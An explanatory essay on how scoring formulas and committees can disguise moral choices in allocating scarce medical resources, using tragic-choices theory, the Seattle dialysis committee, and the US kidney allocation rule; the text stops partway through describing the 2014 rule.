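# How automated decision systems can disguise value-laden allocation choices as technical ones

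## Tragic choices, and how a formula can contain one

When vital resources such as donor organs, ventilators or places in supported housing are scarce, somebody has to decide who goes without. Institutions increasingly make that decision with the help of a formula that ranks patients, a model that predicts who will survive, or an AI adviser. The decision still rests on a moral value. One hospital may hold that the sickest patient comes first, another that an organ should go where it will add the most years of life, and medical tests cannot show which hospital is right. Does handing the decision to an automated system hide that value from the people the decision affects?

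Disguising an allocation means presenting it so that the people affected cannot tell that anyone chose a value, whether or not anybody intended this. An official may hide an unpopular priority on purpose, or an engineer may build one into a score without noticing. Either way, the patient sees a number instead of the choice behind it.

### Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory

The classic account of why societies do this, *Tragic Choices* (1978), predates the software. In it, the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies hand out goods such as kidney dialysis and burdens such as military service. A *tragic choice* is a decision about who gets a scarce, vital good in which every option sacrifices a value the society holds. Restating the theory in Time during the Covid-19 pandemic, Bobbitt argued that these choices are tragic because, in addition to the deaths,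 they damage values such as the pricelessness of life. He distinguished them from the philosophers' puzzle about a driver who must swerve into one person or another, because it is societies that make tragic choices, and they do so predictably, year after year.

Calabresi and Bobbitt distinguish two kinds of decision. A *first-order decision* sets how much of a scarce good to provide, such as how many ventilators to buy or how many dialysis machines to fund. A *second-order decision* determines who receives it. Second-order decisions attract more notice because they affect identifiable patients, while first-order decisions are easier to mistake for facts of nature. Tejani (2024), in *Calabresi's invite*, quotes the book's view that scarcity comes from a society's unwillingness to give up enough other things to end the shortage, not from any absolute lack of a resource.

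That view applies to some goods more than others. Marmor and Blustein's *Introduction to Rationing* (1992) draws on the same book to distinguish one organ with two possible recipients from one mammography machine with a month's wait for a routine appointment. More money and better organisation would end the wait but could not immediately produce a second organ, although laws on consent and payment affect the supply of organs over time. Marmor and Blustein were objecting to commentators who called Oregon's plan to ration medical care for the poor sadly inevitable. Those commentators cited the limit on the state's budget for that care, when the limit that mattered was the state's wealth.

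Societies have tried several methods for making second-order decisions. The 1978 Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices* lists markets, responsible political bodies, lotteries and custom, and reports that the book finds each untenable.

A market spares everyone from choosing who gets a good, since it goes to whoever pays. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Calabresi on Merit Goods*, distinguishes two objections to allocating goods this way. Many people object to putting any price on a life or a body part, and Calabresi and Bobbitt called the harm done by pricing itself the "cost of costing". Many also object that the rich can outbid the poor. During the American Civil War, for example, a man with money could buy his way out of the draft, which most Americans would now resent.

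Under accountable politics, officials make the choice and must state and defend a rule. Recognisable groups of people then learn, in public, that they come last. Desmarais-Tremblay notes that people who dislike a market in organs also dislike having the government decide directly who gets a transplant. Bobbitt cites two hospitals, in New Jersey and New York, that withdrew their pandemic rules for rationing care once the public saw them.

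Choosing by lottery avoids judging anyone, but it also makes no use of what doctors know about who would survive. Bobbitt doubts that a lottery even achieves equality, because it treats people in very different conditions as if they were the same.

Custom covers habits that nobody designed for the purpose, such as the familiar "first come, first served." According to Bobbitt, the people who manage to come first are those who already have a doctor and insurance, so the rule is less neutral than it feels.

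Calabresi and Bobbitt also closely examined bodies that decide without giving reasons, with the jury as their model. A jury of ordinary citizens decides one case and doesn't explain its verdict, so nobody has to state a general principle about whose life matters less. The committee that chose dialysis patients in Seattle in the 1960s was similar to a jury. But outsiders cannot check whether such a body treats like cases alike. Much the same happens in a hospital with no rule, where each doctor decides at the bedside. Bobbitt uses the term "Hippocratic Paradox" for the way doctors who are each fully devoted to their own patient can together produce gross inequalities of wealth and race.

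Since each method neglects some value, the people who hold that value press for a change, and the new method neglects something else. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book finds this cycle to be the most common pattern. Bobbitt thinks the cycle can reflect well on a society, because it strengthens values that have recently been neglected. He even suggests a randomised sequence of different rules, so that no value is neglected every time over the course of a pandemic.

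Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013) turned this description into advice. They examined the committee that spent almost a decade trying to revise the American rules for allocating donor kidneys, as it struggled to reconcile equality, represented by waiting time, with efficiency, represented by longer survival. The committee talked of "balancing" the two values, which Hoffmaster and Hooker found too vague to guide anyone. They returned to Calabresi and Bobbitt's two aims for public policy, which were to limit the tragedy and to deal with what remains in the least offensive way. Efficiency serves the first aim, since organs that last longer save more life, and equality serves the second. Because no rule can fully satisfy both, they advised policymakers to compromise within each rule and also over time, by having successive rules favour different values.

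The proposal is sensible for a committee that expects to meet again in ten years. It offers less to a patient, because someone who loses out under a rule that favours efficiency is not compensated when the next rule favours equality.

Desmarais-Tremblay reports that the social theorist Jon Elster criticized Calabresi and Bobbitt for putting too much emphasis on symbolic costs and the costs of the process. Desmarais-Tremblay adds that their approach leaves open what "society wants" and how those wants turn into action. This gap matters for software because a committee, an agency or a vendor writes the formula, rather than society as a whole, and whether they left a value unmentioned by design or by oversight depends on what they knew.

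### Evasion and disguise

Bobbitt writes that societies tend to disguise a choice when it requires them to put a price on something they call priceless. The crudest disguise is to deny that there is a choice. In the spring of 2020, Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, declared that his state would not put a dollar figure on human life. Bobbitt called the claim misleading, because governments do trade lives against other goods and anyone with the records can work out the rate. Calabresi had made the same point in a 1985 book with a parable, which Hackney (2014) retells in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*. An evil deity offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, but in exchange a thousand people a year, picked at random, will die horribly. Societies accept such offers all the time, including the motor car, but prefer not to think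 of them that way.

A subtler form is to make the choice but describe it as something else. A legislature approves a hospital budget, an agency runs a scheme for matching organs, and doctors judge who is suitable, but nobody votes on a number of deaths. Desmarais-Tremblay describes these mixed arrangements as fragile compromises that keep tragic choices out of direct public view. Calabresi seems to have thought that they survive because they carry the lowest moral cost. Marmor and Blustein give an example from health policy. Promoters of "clinical guidelines" presented them as a way to set rules on who gets which treatment without denying anyone anything useful, which Marmor and Blustein call "rationing without pain".

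One of Calabresi's examples, also in Hackney, is similar to what a formula can do. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that accident rates differ by race and that the law forbids insurers to charge by race. An insurer that wants to maximise profit will look for other signs of risk, perhaps whether a driver plays a certain kind of music loudly. If the substitute tracks race closely enough, the premiums will be much the same as they would have been without the ban. The public may feel better about them, but the drivers who pay more will suspect that they are scapegoats. This can happen even if every figure in the insurer's tables is accurate and no one at the company has lied.

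### Need, utility and benefit

In a 1992 book, Elster named the study of these decisions *local justice*. It examines how particular institutions, such as a draft board, a transplant agency or a selective school, share out scarce goods and unavoidable burdens. The principles that suit one institution may not suit another, and decisions that each look fair can together disadvantage one group of people.

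Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, brought the idea to computer scientists. Many of Elster's principles, such as status, age, waiting time, influence and lotteries, need no prediction. Das concentrates on those that need it, and assumes for simplicity that a single number can express how well off a person is. Three goals follow.

*Need* gives priority to the person who would be worst off without the good, as most American homelessness services try to do. *Utility* gives priority to the person who will be best off with it, as when an elite public school admits children who are already gifted. *Benefit* gives priority to the person for whom the good makes the biggest difference, as in battlefield triage, where medics pass over both the soldiers who will recover anyway and those nobody can save.

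Each of the three goals can lead to a different choice of patient. Suppose there is one donor organ for three patients, and doctors know exactly how long each will live.

| Patient | Years of life without the organ | Years of life with the organ | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| R | 2 | 17 | 15 |

If the organ is allocated by need, P gets it, because P will die soonest. If it is allocated by utility, Q gets it, because Q will live longest with it. If it is allocated by benefit, R gets it. A lottery gives each patient a one-in-three chance. Nobody in the story disputes the figures in the table, and there is a respectable principle for choosing each patient.

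Utility in this sense differs from utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best action produces the greatest total good. The three patients live a total of 12 years if P gets the organ, 21 if Q does (1 + 18 + 2), and 22 if R does. The lottery averages a little over 18. A utilitarian who counts only years of life therefore sides with benefit and chooses R. Das warns against confusing utility with utilitarianism in systems that offer several kinds of help.

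Putting P first gives up those ten years, and many institutions accept such a loss. Transplant programmes, for example, commonly favour the sickest even where treating healthier patients earlier would produce better results overall. Das suggests they do so because people find it corrosive to think that society might abandon them. He also cites his work with colleagues on how much efficiency a society loses by adopting a given principle of fairness. The loss was often smaller for benefit than for need, which may help explain why people accept triage in short emergencies.

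*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) likewise finds that the ethical debate about transplants narrows to two principles that often conflict, favouring the worst-off and maximising total benefit. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) points out that no moral theory commands general agreement and that both pure positions have absurd implications. Pure equality would give every resource to the worst-off until they drew level with everyone else, and pure utilitarianism would take organs from one healthy person to save several sick ones. Most plausibly both considerations matter, so an allocation rule has to set how much weight each one gets.

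### The parts of an allocation rule

An *allocation rule* is any fixed procedure, on paper or in software, that ranks or selects the people who will receive the good. It can be as simple as "sickest first" or as complex as a program with two hundred inputs. Adopting one means judging that the listed considerations should decide every case and that anything off the list, such as a patient's young children, should be ignored.

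A *target* is the quantity a prediction model estimates, such as survival at five years or next year's cost. Choosing it is usually the largest value judgment in the system. Predicting how long patients would live without the organ allows ranking by need, and predicting how long they would live with it allows ranking by utility. Ranking by benefit requires subtracting the first estimate from the second. A manager could call any of these efficient, but Bobbitt argues that efficiency has no content until someone names a goal, just as the best route between two places depends on whether the traveller wants scenery or low fuel consumption. He also notes that "the most vulnerable" is no clearer. In the table it could mean P, who is nearest to death, or R, who has the most years to lose.

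A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Liver transplant programmes use the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) to measure the severity of a patient's disease. Homelessness services have used the VI-SPDAT score to measure vulnerability, though Das notes concerns about its validity. Whoever picks a proxy decides which mismatches between the proxy and the real concern are tolerable, and who will bear them. A patient whose illness shows up poorly in the chosen measurements ranks below equally ill patients whose illness shows up well. People can also shade their answers to raise a score, and Das mentions reports of this from homelessness services in Los Angeles. He thinks machine learning could help by predicting something closer to the real concern, such as the chance that a family will stay housed.

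A *horizon* is the length of future time over which a model counts benefits. It looks like a technical setting, and sometimes the available data dictate it, since a registry that has followed patients for five years has no twenty-year outcomes. With a five-year horizon, P gains four years, Q gains one and R gains three. The benefit rule, which chose R when it counted whole lifetimes, now chooses P. P and R tie at a horizon of seven years, and beyond that the rule chooses R again. A utility rule with a five-year horizon cannot separate the patients, because all three live at least that long with the organ. Whoever sets a horizon decides that the years beyond it do not matter, and in this example nearly all of those years belong to Q and R.

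A *threshold* is a cut-off score that determines how an institution treats a person. Suppose surgeons decline anyone expected to live less than ten years with the organ. P is then excluded before any ranking begins, despite having the greatest need. With a five-year threshold, P would be considered. Two patients on either side of the line may differ by only a few weeks of expected life, but one of them has no chance of receiving the organ. Setting the threshold is a value judgment about how poor a person's prospects must be before an institution may give up on them.

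A *weight* is the number that fixes how much one consideration counts against another in a score. Give each patient an urgency figure equal to ten minus their years without the organ, which makes 9 for P, 6 for Q and 8 for R. Then combine urgency with the years gained, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × urgency + (1 − *w*) × years gained

- P: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*
- Q: 6*w* + 14(1 − *w*) = 14 − 8*w*
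- R: 8*w* + 15(1 − *w*) = 15 − 7*w*

With equal weights (*w* = 1/2), P, Q and R score 7, 10 and 11.5, so R gets the organ. Q can never win, because R is more urgent than Q and also gains more. Q's one advantage, the longest life after surgery, is not in the formula, so whoever chose the two ingredients had ruled Q out before anyone discussed weights. P overtakes R only when 5 + 4*w* is greater than 15 − 7*w*, which requires *w* to be greater than 10/11 (about 0.91).

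P is one point more urgent than R, and R gains ten more years than P. The fraction therefore means that P should come first only if being one year closer to death counts for more than ten extra years of life. Somebody may sincerely believe that. A better survival study could change any entry in the table, and so move the crossing point, but no study could show which side of that point the weight should be on.

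Publishing the weight would not be enough to let an outsider see the choice, either, because a weight's effect depends on the units it multiplies. Suppose a hospital announces that urgency counts for 90 percent of its score. On the figures above, R still wins, by 8.7 to 8.6. But if its programmers first put both ingredients on a common scale, a routine step, by dividing urgency by 10 and years gained by 15, the crossing point falls to 20/23, or about 0.87, and P wins with the same 90 percent weight.

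Rules that mix urgency with benefit are nonetheless common in transplantation. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (2025) notes that these compromises vary from organ to organ and are "not clearly justified". There may be a deeper obstacle to justifying them. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023) describes someone with a billion dollars to spend on health and the most refined standard possible for combining total health with need. Even that standard could leave two very different allocations at the top, neither worse than the other. They need not be equally good, because then the slightest improvement to one would make it better than the other, and it is not clear that it would. A score always produces an order, so if the argument is right, some of that order has no basis in the values the score is meant to express.

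### Wrong predictions, undeclared goals and disputed goals

Suppose the organ goes to R, and P's family protests that the computer got it wrong. The complaint could mean several things, each with a different remedy.

They might mean that the prediction is wrong. Perhaps R would live 6 years with the organ, not 17. R would then gain only 4 years, and by the hospital's own goal the organ should have gone to Q. This is a factual error that better data or a better model can reduce, but Das explains why it is hard to eliminate. Human behavior is harder to predict than much else that machine learning deals with. A benefit rule also depends on a comparison nobody can observe, because the same patient cannot both receive the organ and go without it. And where an institution has rarely helped a certain kind of person, there is little data on how such people would fare.

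Alternatively, every prediction may be right while the goal is undeclared. The hospital told families that organs go to "the most suitable patient", while its program ranked patients by years gained. The program works as designed, so an audit of its accuracy would find no problem. But the families don't know that somebody chose to put benefit ahead of need. Administrators may have kept quiet to avoid controversy, or the programmers may have used the survival data they had without thinking of it as a moral decision. Either way, the choice is disguised from the families, and the remedy is to publish the target, the time horizon, the weights and their units.

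Calling a criterion "medical" makes an undeclared goal easy to miss. In *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds*, Moorlock, Ives and colleagues (2015) interviewed 20 potential donors, 9 potential recipients and 11 transplant staff about donors who want a say in who receives their organs. The participants preferred donation without conditions, and Moorlock and colleagues concluded that this preference rested on a false distinction between "medical" and "non-medical" criteria. Forty interviews cannot show how widespread the distinction is, but the case of the three patients shows why it fails. How long a patient would live without the organ and how long with it are both medical facts, but which of them should determine who receives the organ is not a medical question.

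Finally, the family may reject a goal that the hospital has openly declared. In this case, officials announced years ago that organs go to whoever gains the most life, and the predictions are sound. The hospital has made no error and disguised nothing, but P's family believes that the sickest should come first. The legal scholar Govind Persad, writing about how courts and regulators handle risk, argues that lay people and experts often agree on the facts but judge them differently. P's family, for example, can accept every survival figure the hospital shows them and still think the organ went to the wrong person. Experts who meet this kind of resistance tend to assume that the public has misunderstood the numbers.

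## The Seattle dialysis committee, 1961 to 1972

In the early 1960s, seven Seattle citizens decided which kidney patients would receive life-saving dialysis. They had no formula and few instructions. Within a year of the first selections, a national magazine described their process, so the public could see that people were making these choices and could argue about the values involved.

### Why there were so few places

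When both kidneys fail permanently, waste builds up in the blood and the patient soon dies. A dialysis machine can clean the blood, and doctors had working machines by the 1940s. But *Ressources limitées et sélection de patients* (Laroche, 1998) explains that each session required a new cut into an artery, and after a number of sessions no usable site remained. Dialysis could carry someone through a temporary failure but not a permanent one. In March 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm and joined an artery to a vein, so staff could connect the machine repeatedly. *What Scribner Wrought*, by the legal scholar Sallie Sanford, reports that his first patient, a machinist named Clyde Shields, lived eleven more years.

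The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines. Each patient needed a machine two nights a week, so the center could treat about nine people. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* gives the capacity as 12 and the number in need as 60. Patients who began treatment needed it for life, so places rarely came free.

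A lack of money caused most of the shortage. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the foundation that financed the centre expected it to support itself after three years. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, a first-order decision about how much dialysis to fund had forced a second-order decision about who would get it. Many doctors also thought that, even with unlimited funds, centres should not open elsewhere until Seattle had finished a two-year trial.

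### How the committee chose

The doctors wanted other people to make the final choice. Laroche reports that general practitioners were already pressing for their own patients, and that the centre's administrators did not want to be resented for choosing between people who were medically almost equal. They therefore proposed that a board of physicians remove unsuitable candidates and a lay committee then choose among the rest. The county medical society appointed an unpaid committee of a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

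Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in the Life magazine article "They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies". The members kept their own names secret and asked not to know the patients' names, so they identified patients by number. They discussed drawing straws but decided against it. At their second meeting they listed the factors they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance, future potential and references. At their third meeting they agreed to consider only residents of Washington state, reasoning that state taxes had paid for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary.

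Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. Two places were about to open for five candidates, and the centre's medical director told the committee to treat all five as equally urgent. One candidate, a housewife from Walla Walla, would have had to move her family across the state to Seattle, and the banker argued for ruling her out because her husband could not pay for the move. The housewife on the committee favoured a chemist and an accountant because they had the best education and so, she thought, the most to offer society. According to Sanford, the banker answered that both men had provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden the public. The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half, the committee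 chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker, who had six.

At this meeting, the committee counted a lack of money against the woman from Walla Walla, but also counted having enough money against the chemist and the accountant. It had agreed on which factors to consider, but not on how much each should count or even whether a given factor should raise or lower a candidate's chances. Members applied their own weights. The lawyer believed in contribution to society, though he doubted he would put a great symphony ahead of a mother of six. The labour leader said that jobs, education and wealth meant nothing to him and that he looked for willpower and religion. The minister leaned towards parents of younger children. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do best to father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same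 disease.

### What the public could see

Life had sent Alexander to report on Scribner's invention, but she focused her article on the committee. The article ran to 10,000 words, the longest the magazine ever published, and opened with a photograph of the members sitting in shadow. An NBC documentary, "Who Shall Live?", followed in 1965.

The most influential attack on the committee came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in the 1967–68 volume of the UCLA Law Review. They argued that it had measured human worth by a "middle-class suburban value system" that would penalise creative people who did not conform. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Sanford reports that they had no favourite replacement, but thought any of the criteria they had considered, however imperfect, better than comparing people's social worth case by case.

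The evidence supports part of this charge. By late 1962 the centre's five patients were an oil company employee, a car salesman, a physicist, an engineer and an aircraft worker. Five selections are too few to establish a pattern, and choosing an aircraft worker over a chemist does not suggest a simple preference for education or income. But the members' discussion of church work and remarriage leaves little doubt that they were applying the standards of their own social circle. The banker defended the committee by saying it was only "picking guinea pigs for experimental purposes". Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that an experiment might justify wide discretion at the start, but argued that justice required a fair and open procedure once the treatment was known to work.

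Even after the publicity, rejected patients could learn little about why they had been turned down. In the documentary, a man on dialysis was asked why others had been rejected, and he said he didn't know whether the reason was medical, psychological or a lack of $30,000. The centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. Another Seattle patient, who was 18 at the time of the review, told the National Kidney Foundation about learning only much later that the family had needed either good insurance or $30,000.

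Seattle therefore shows that outsiders can object, and that their objections can last, when they can see that a choice is being made and roughly what goes into it. In 2009, draft federal guidance on rationing ventilators cited the "public firestorm" over Seattle as a reason to reject overall social worth as a criterion. The case is weaker evidence that people cannot bear openness itself, because the committee never published a complete rule, and its best-known critics disliked its standards and wanted the process to be more open. The American Medical Association's *Ethical Considerations in the Allocation of Organs and Other Scarce Medical Resources* (1993) advised doctors to explain allocation policies to the public and to patients who are refused. South Africa's Western Cape has gone further with dialysis. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes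 how laypeople, patients, lawyers and ethicists there helped draft priority categories, which the provincial government formally adopted, with a right of appeal.

### Chance, usefulness or a mixture

Philosophers asked what should replace the committee's judgment. A teaching essay on triage from Queensborough Community College describes three of their answers, all of which concern patients who have already passed a medical screening.

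In 1970, James Childress argued for choosing patients by chance, either by lottery or by first come, first served. He thought that ranking people by usefulness was impractical, because nobody can agree on the weights, keep prejudice out or reliably predict what a person will contribute. He also thought it wrong in principle, because it reduces people to their social roles and destroys a patient's trust that the doctor is on their side. He believed that self-interested people who had to pick a rule without knowing their own talents or social standing would pick chance, because nothing else guarantees each of them an equal opportunity. A lottery would also expose the rich to the same risk as everyone else, which might encourage them to pay for an end to the shortage.

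The self-interest argument works best when the candidates have similar prospects. If one patient would live twenty years on dialysis and another only two, people who did not know which of them they would be might well prefer a rule that favours the longer life. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) make a related objection, that treating people equally often fails to treat them as equals. They would keep the lottery, which is simple and hard to corrupt, but only as one part of a larger system. Childress himself allowed an exception for someone so indispensable that the community would take the treatment back from another patient to save them. He gave no clear test for this exception, so it could bring back judgments of social worth. Bobbitt pointed out that first come, first served also favours people who already have a doctor, because they tend to arrive first.

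At least one hospital tried a lottery. *91 Patients selected for dialysis*, an extract from a 1969 investigation in the Columbia Law Review, describes a Los Angeles hospital that put the names of eligible patients into a hat and drew until its programme was full. Names not drawn went back in for later rounds. But the hospital excluded alcoholics and criminals from the draw.

Marc Basson, by contrast, regarded lifesaving equipment as a social resource because public grants and charities pay for most of it. He thought it should go where society gets the most in return, and he used "social utility" to mean a patient's usefulness to others, not how long the patient would live. A standing committee would consult experts, correct for public prejudice and learn from its mistakes. Its criteria would include economic productivity, dependants, prospects of recovery and likely cultural contributions,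 and it would use chance only when candidates were roughly equal. Basson answered the complaint that nobody can weigh a poet against a dentist by arguing that such comparisons are difficult but not impossible.

That reply answers Childress's practical objection better than his moral one. Even with perfect predictions and agreed weights, Basson's committee would still tell some people they were not useful enough to save. Basson argued that everyone gains from living among the productive people it would choose, but a patient who dies for lack of a machine gains very little. Childress also thought patients would find rejection on grounds of worth unbearable, while Basson thought those selected might feel better for believing they deserved to live. Interviews with patients could test both claims, but the essay reports none.

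Nicholas Rescher combined the two approaches. He proposed that a committee first narrow the field using five factors: the likelihood of success, life expectancy, family responsibilities, future contributions and past services. He suggested giving the two medical factors together the same weight as the three social ones, with the committee treating the tally as a guide rather than a rule. A lottery would then choose among the remaining candidates. Rescher wanted the lottery partly for honesty, because every such system is imperfect and a lottery would keep the selection from looking mechanical and unerring.

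Of the three proposals, this one is the closest to an allocation rule with explicit weights, and its lottery is sensible because small differences between people mean little. But only people who pass the first stage enter the lottery, and that stage relies on the same comparisons of worth that caused the trouble in Seattle. Because the tally only guides the committee, an outsider also could not check the result against it.

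The essay's solution is to appoint people of proven good judgment and let them decide which principle fits each case. Seattle had more or less tried this. The committee worked without fixed principles, and Alexander thought its members were high-minded and good-hearted.

### The doctors' screening

Before the lay committee considered any candidates, the physicians recommended refusing everyone over 45, because older patients tended to develop other serious illnesses, and children, who might find the treatment terrifying and might not grow on the restricted diet. Besides these medical reasons, Alexander reports that accepting children would have meant rejecting parents with children of their own. This reason rests on a judgment about whose death matters more, which no medical test could support.

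This screening drew much less criticism. Jonsen and Edwards, in *Resource Allocation*, describe the first criterion as likelihood of medical benefit and attribute the discrimination to the "social worth" criteria that followed. The Queensborough essay assumes for the sake of argument that the medical sorting was relatively unproblematic. Yet Robert Veatch, in *Equality, Justice, and Rightness in Allocating Health Care*, warned that "appeals to medical criteria may simply be social criteria in disguise". For example, he noted that poorer patients often do worse after a transplant because they have less education, money and support at home. A doctor can therefore accurately call them poor medical risks, but the effect is still to select by class. The *Harveian Oration 2025* quotes Shaldon, a London dialysis pioneer, whose description of the patients best suited to long-term treatment included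 a stable marriage, a home of their own, private transport and sufficient income.

There is no sign that the Seattle doctors meant to deceive anyone. They explained their exclusions to the committee, and Life magazine published them. But a family told that their child was "medically unsuitable" would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had weighed the child's claim to treatment against that of somebody's father. The same difficulty persists in transplantation, where clinicians consider whether a candidate follows medical advice. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* finds no commonly accepted measure of adherence and wide variation between centres.

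### What the 1972 law changed

Seattle stopped choosing among patients before Congress acted. Sanford, relying on the centre's own history, dates the end to 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations could cover every eligible patient whom doctors referred. University of Washington Magazine dates it to 1967 and credits home dialysis, which freed beds at the centre. On either account, the choosing ended because more treatment was available, not because anyone had found a better way to choose.

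Federal money did the same for the rest of the country. Publicity helped, and so did years of lobbying, during which one patient underwent dialysis in front of a congressional committee. Finally, Senator Russell Long, who had just lost a provision on prescription drugs, demanded the kidney provision in return. President Nixon signed the law on October 30, 1972. It extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to people of any age with permanent kidney failure if they or their parents had the necessary work record. By changing the first-order decision about how much treatment to fund, Congress removed most of the second-order decision about who would receive it. Some people remained without coverage. In 2009, an Atlanta hospital closed a dialysis unit that served 51 uninsured patients, most of them undocumented immigrants.

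The programme cost far more than its sponsors had expected. Sanford gives these figures:

| Year | Patients | Cost | Cost in 1974 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 16,000 | $229 million | $229 million |
| 1988 | 135,000 | $3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2007 | 437,000 | $23.9 billion | $5.7 billion |

After inflation, spending per patient fell slightly, from $14,300 in 1974 to about $13,000 in 2007. Nearly all the growth in total spending came from the number of patients. Rettig (1977), in *End-Stage Renal Disease and the ''Cost'' of Medical Technology*, blamed poor initial estimates and the failure to move many patients to cheaper home dialysis. The definition of a suitable patient had also changed. A government committee in the 1960s expected fewer than 40 new patients a year per million people, and by the time Sanford wrote there were about 400. Their median age was over 64, and most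 had other illnesses. Doctors had become better at treating such patients, but the old age limit of 45 had evidently reflected the shortage of machines as well as the state of medicine.

Paying for everyone with one disease also left less for other patients. Congress hesitated to offer similar cover for other illnesses largely because this programme had cost so much. Someone with a failing heart might therefore go without help partly because Congress had chosen to pay for kidney treatment, but no committee compared the two patients, and there was no meeting for a magazine to photograph.

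The 1972 law paid for kidney transplants as well as dialysis, but Congress could not buy donor kidneys the way it bought machines. The supply of kidneys depends on deaths, consent and, as Jonsen and Edwards note, a social preference for voluntary donation over a market or routine removal. Dialysis may lengthen the waiting list for transplants, since it keeps alive people who would once have died before a kidney became available.

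## The United States rule for allocating donor kidneys

In the United States, a computer program ranks the patients waiting for a donor kidney. Its current version took effect on December 4, 2014, after patients, doctors and officials had spent about ten years arguing over the values in it. The body responsible published the formulas, but the people in that debate still overlooked a choice that delayed transplants for thousands of Black patients.

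Transplants between strangers became practical in the early 1980s, when the drug cyclosporine stopped patients' immune systems from attacking the new organ. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 banned the sale of organs and called for a national computer system to match donated organs with patients on medical criteria. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and for decades a nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the network under a federal contract. When a donor dies, the system ranks the compatible patients, and a regional organ procurement organisation offers the kidney for each patient in turn until a hospital accepts it. In July 2012, 92,696 people were waiting, and surgeons were transplanting roughly 11,000 kidneys from deceased donors each year.

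### Tissue matching and waiting time

At first the program gave great weight to tissue matching, which checks how closely proteins on the donor's kidney resemble the patient's. A close match helped a transplant last, though the benefit of a partial match was much less certain than that of a perfect one. But these proteins vary with ancestry. Kidney failure was about three times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, while the donors resembled the general population, so matching tended to favour white patients, as David Robinson and Rosenblat discussed in a public talk. Robinson, whose book *Voices in the Code* tells the history of the kidney rule, suspects that matching also appealed to doctors because it spared them from saying outright who should come first. If he is right, matching made a value choice look like a medical one, though nobody need have intended this.

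Better drugs made matching less important, and waiting time gradually became the main factor. In 2012, OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* acknowledged that people might see priority by waiting time as fair, but objected that it neither prevented deaths on the waiting list nor lengthened lives after surgery. A kidney that could work for decades might go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient received an old kidney and later rejoined the list for another. Waiting time also counted only from when a hospital put the patient on the list. Someone who had been on dialysis for three years before a doctor mentioned transplants got no credit for those years, which is the same unfairness Bobbitt saw in "first come, first served".

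### Ranking patients by years gained

In 2004 the network's board told its kidney committee to consider ranking patients by how much longer a transplant would let them live. Hoffmaster and Hooker found this same committee's talk of "balancing" too vague. The committee's first plan was a benefit rule called *life years from transplant*, or LYFT. For each kidney, the program would predict how long each patient would live with that kidney, subtract how long the same patient would live on dialysis, and put the patient with the largest difference first.

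Some doctors liked the plan because it treated a year of life as equally valuable whoever lived it. Others objected at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker that day without a medical degree or doctorate. He argued that the plan would punish him for looking after himself, because his kidneys had lasted until he was too old to rank highly. His daughters, who had inherited the disease, would face the same penalty.

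A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated the results and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over fifty would fall by about half. Another objection concerned race. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that people who have lacked good medical care tend to be sicker, so a rule that ranks patients by expected years of life would penalise them again for that lack.

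Accounts differ on why the committee dropped the plan. Robinson attributes the decision to the plan's unfairness to older patients. OPTN blamed complexity, because a patient's rank could change sharply from one kidney to the next and hospitals could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Both reasons may have contributed. The committee does not seem to have been disguising a moral objection as a technical one, since OPTN openly discussed age discrimination in the same document as the reason for abandoning a later draft.

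That draft, published in February 2011, is known as the 20/80 proposal. The best fifth of kidneys would go first to the fifth of patients expected to live longest. The other four-fifths of kidneys would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The proposal was much easier to understand than LYFT. Robinson says its designers wanted to change which kidneys each age group received without changing any group's chance of a transplant.

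In August 2011 the committee received feedback that age matching broke the federal Age Discrimination Act because it used age as an arbitrary dividing line. *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), Stanford HAI's summary of a seminar by Robinson, describes this as the government's position. The committee consulted lawyers and gave up age matching. It had also tried sorting patients and kidneys into five bands of quality, but patients in some bands would have waited much longer than those in others. The committee kept only the part of the 20/80 proposal that concerned the best kidneys.

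### How the 2014 rule works

The program first grades the kidney by estimating the risk that it will fail. It takes ten facts about the donor, including age, height, weight, diabetes, high blood pressure and cause of death, weights each by a number that statisticians estimated from nearly 70,000 earlier transplants, and adds them up. It then converts the sum into a percentile called the Kidney Donor Profile Index. A kidney at 20 percent has a higher estimated risk of failure than a fifth of the kidneys recovered the year before, so a lower score is better.

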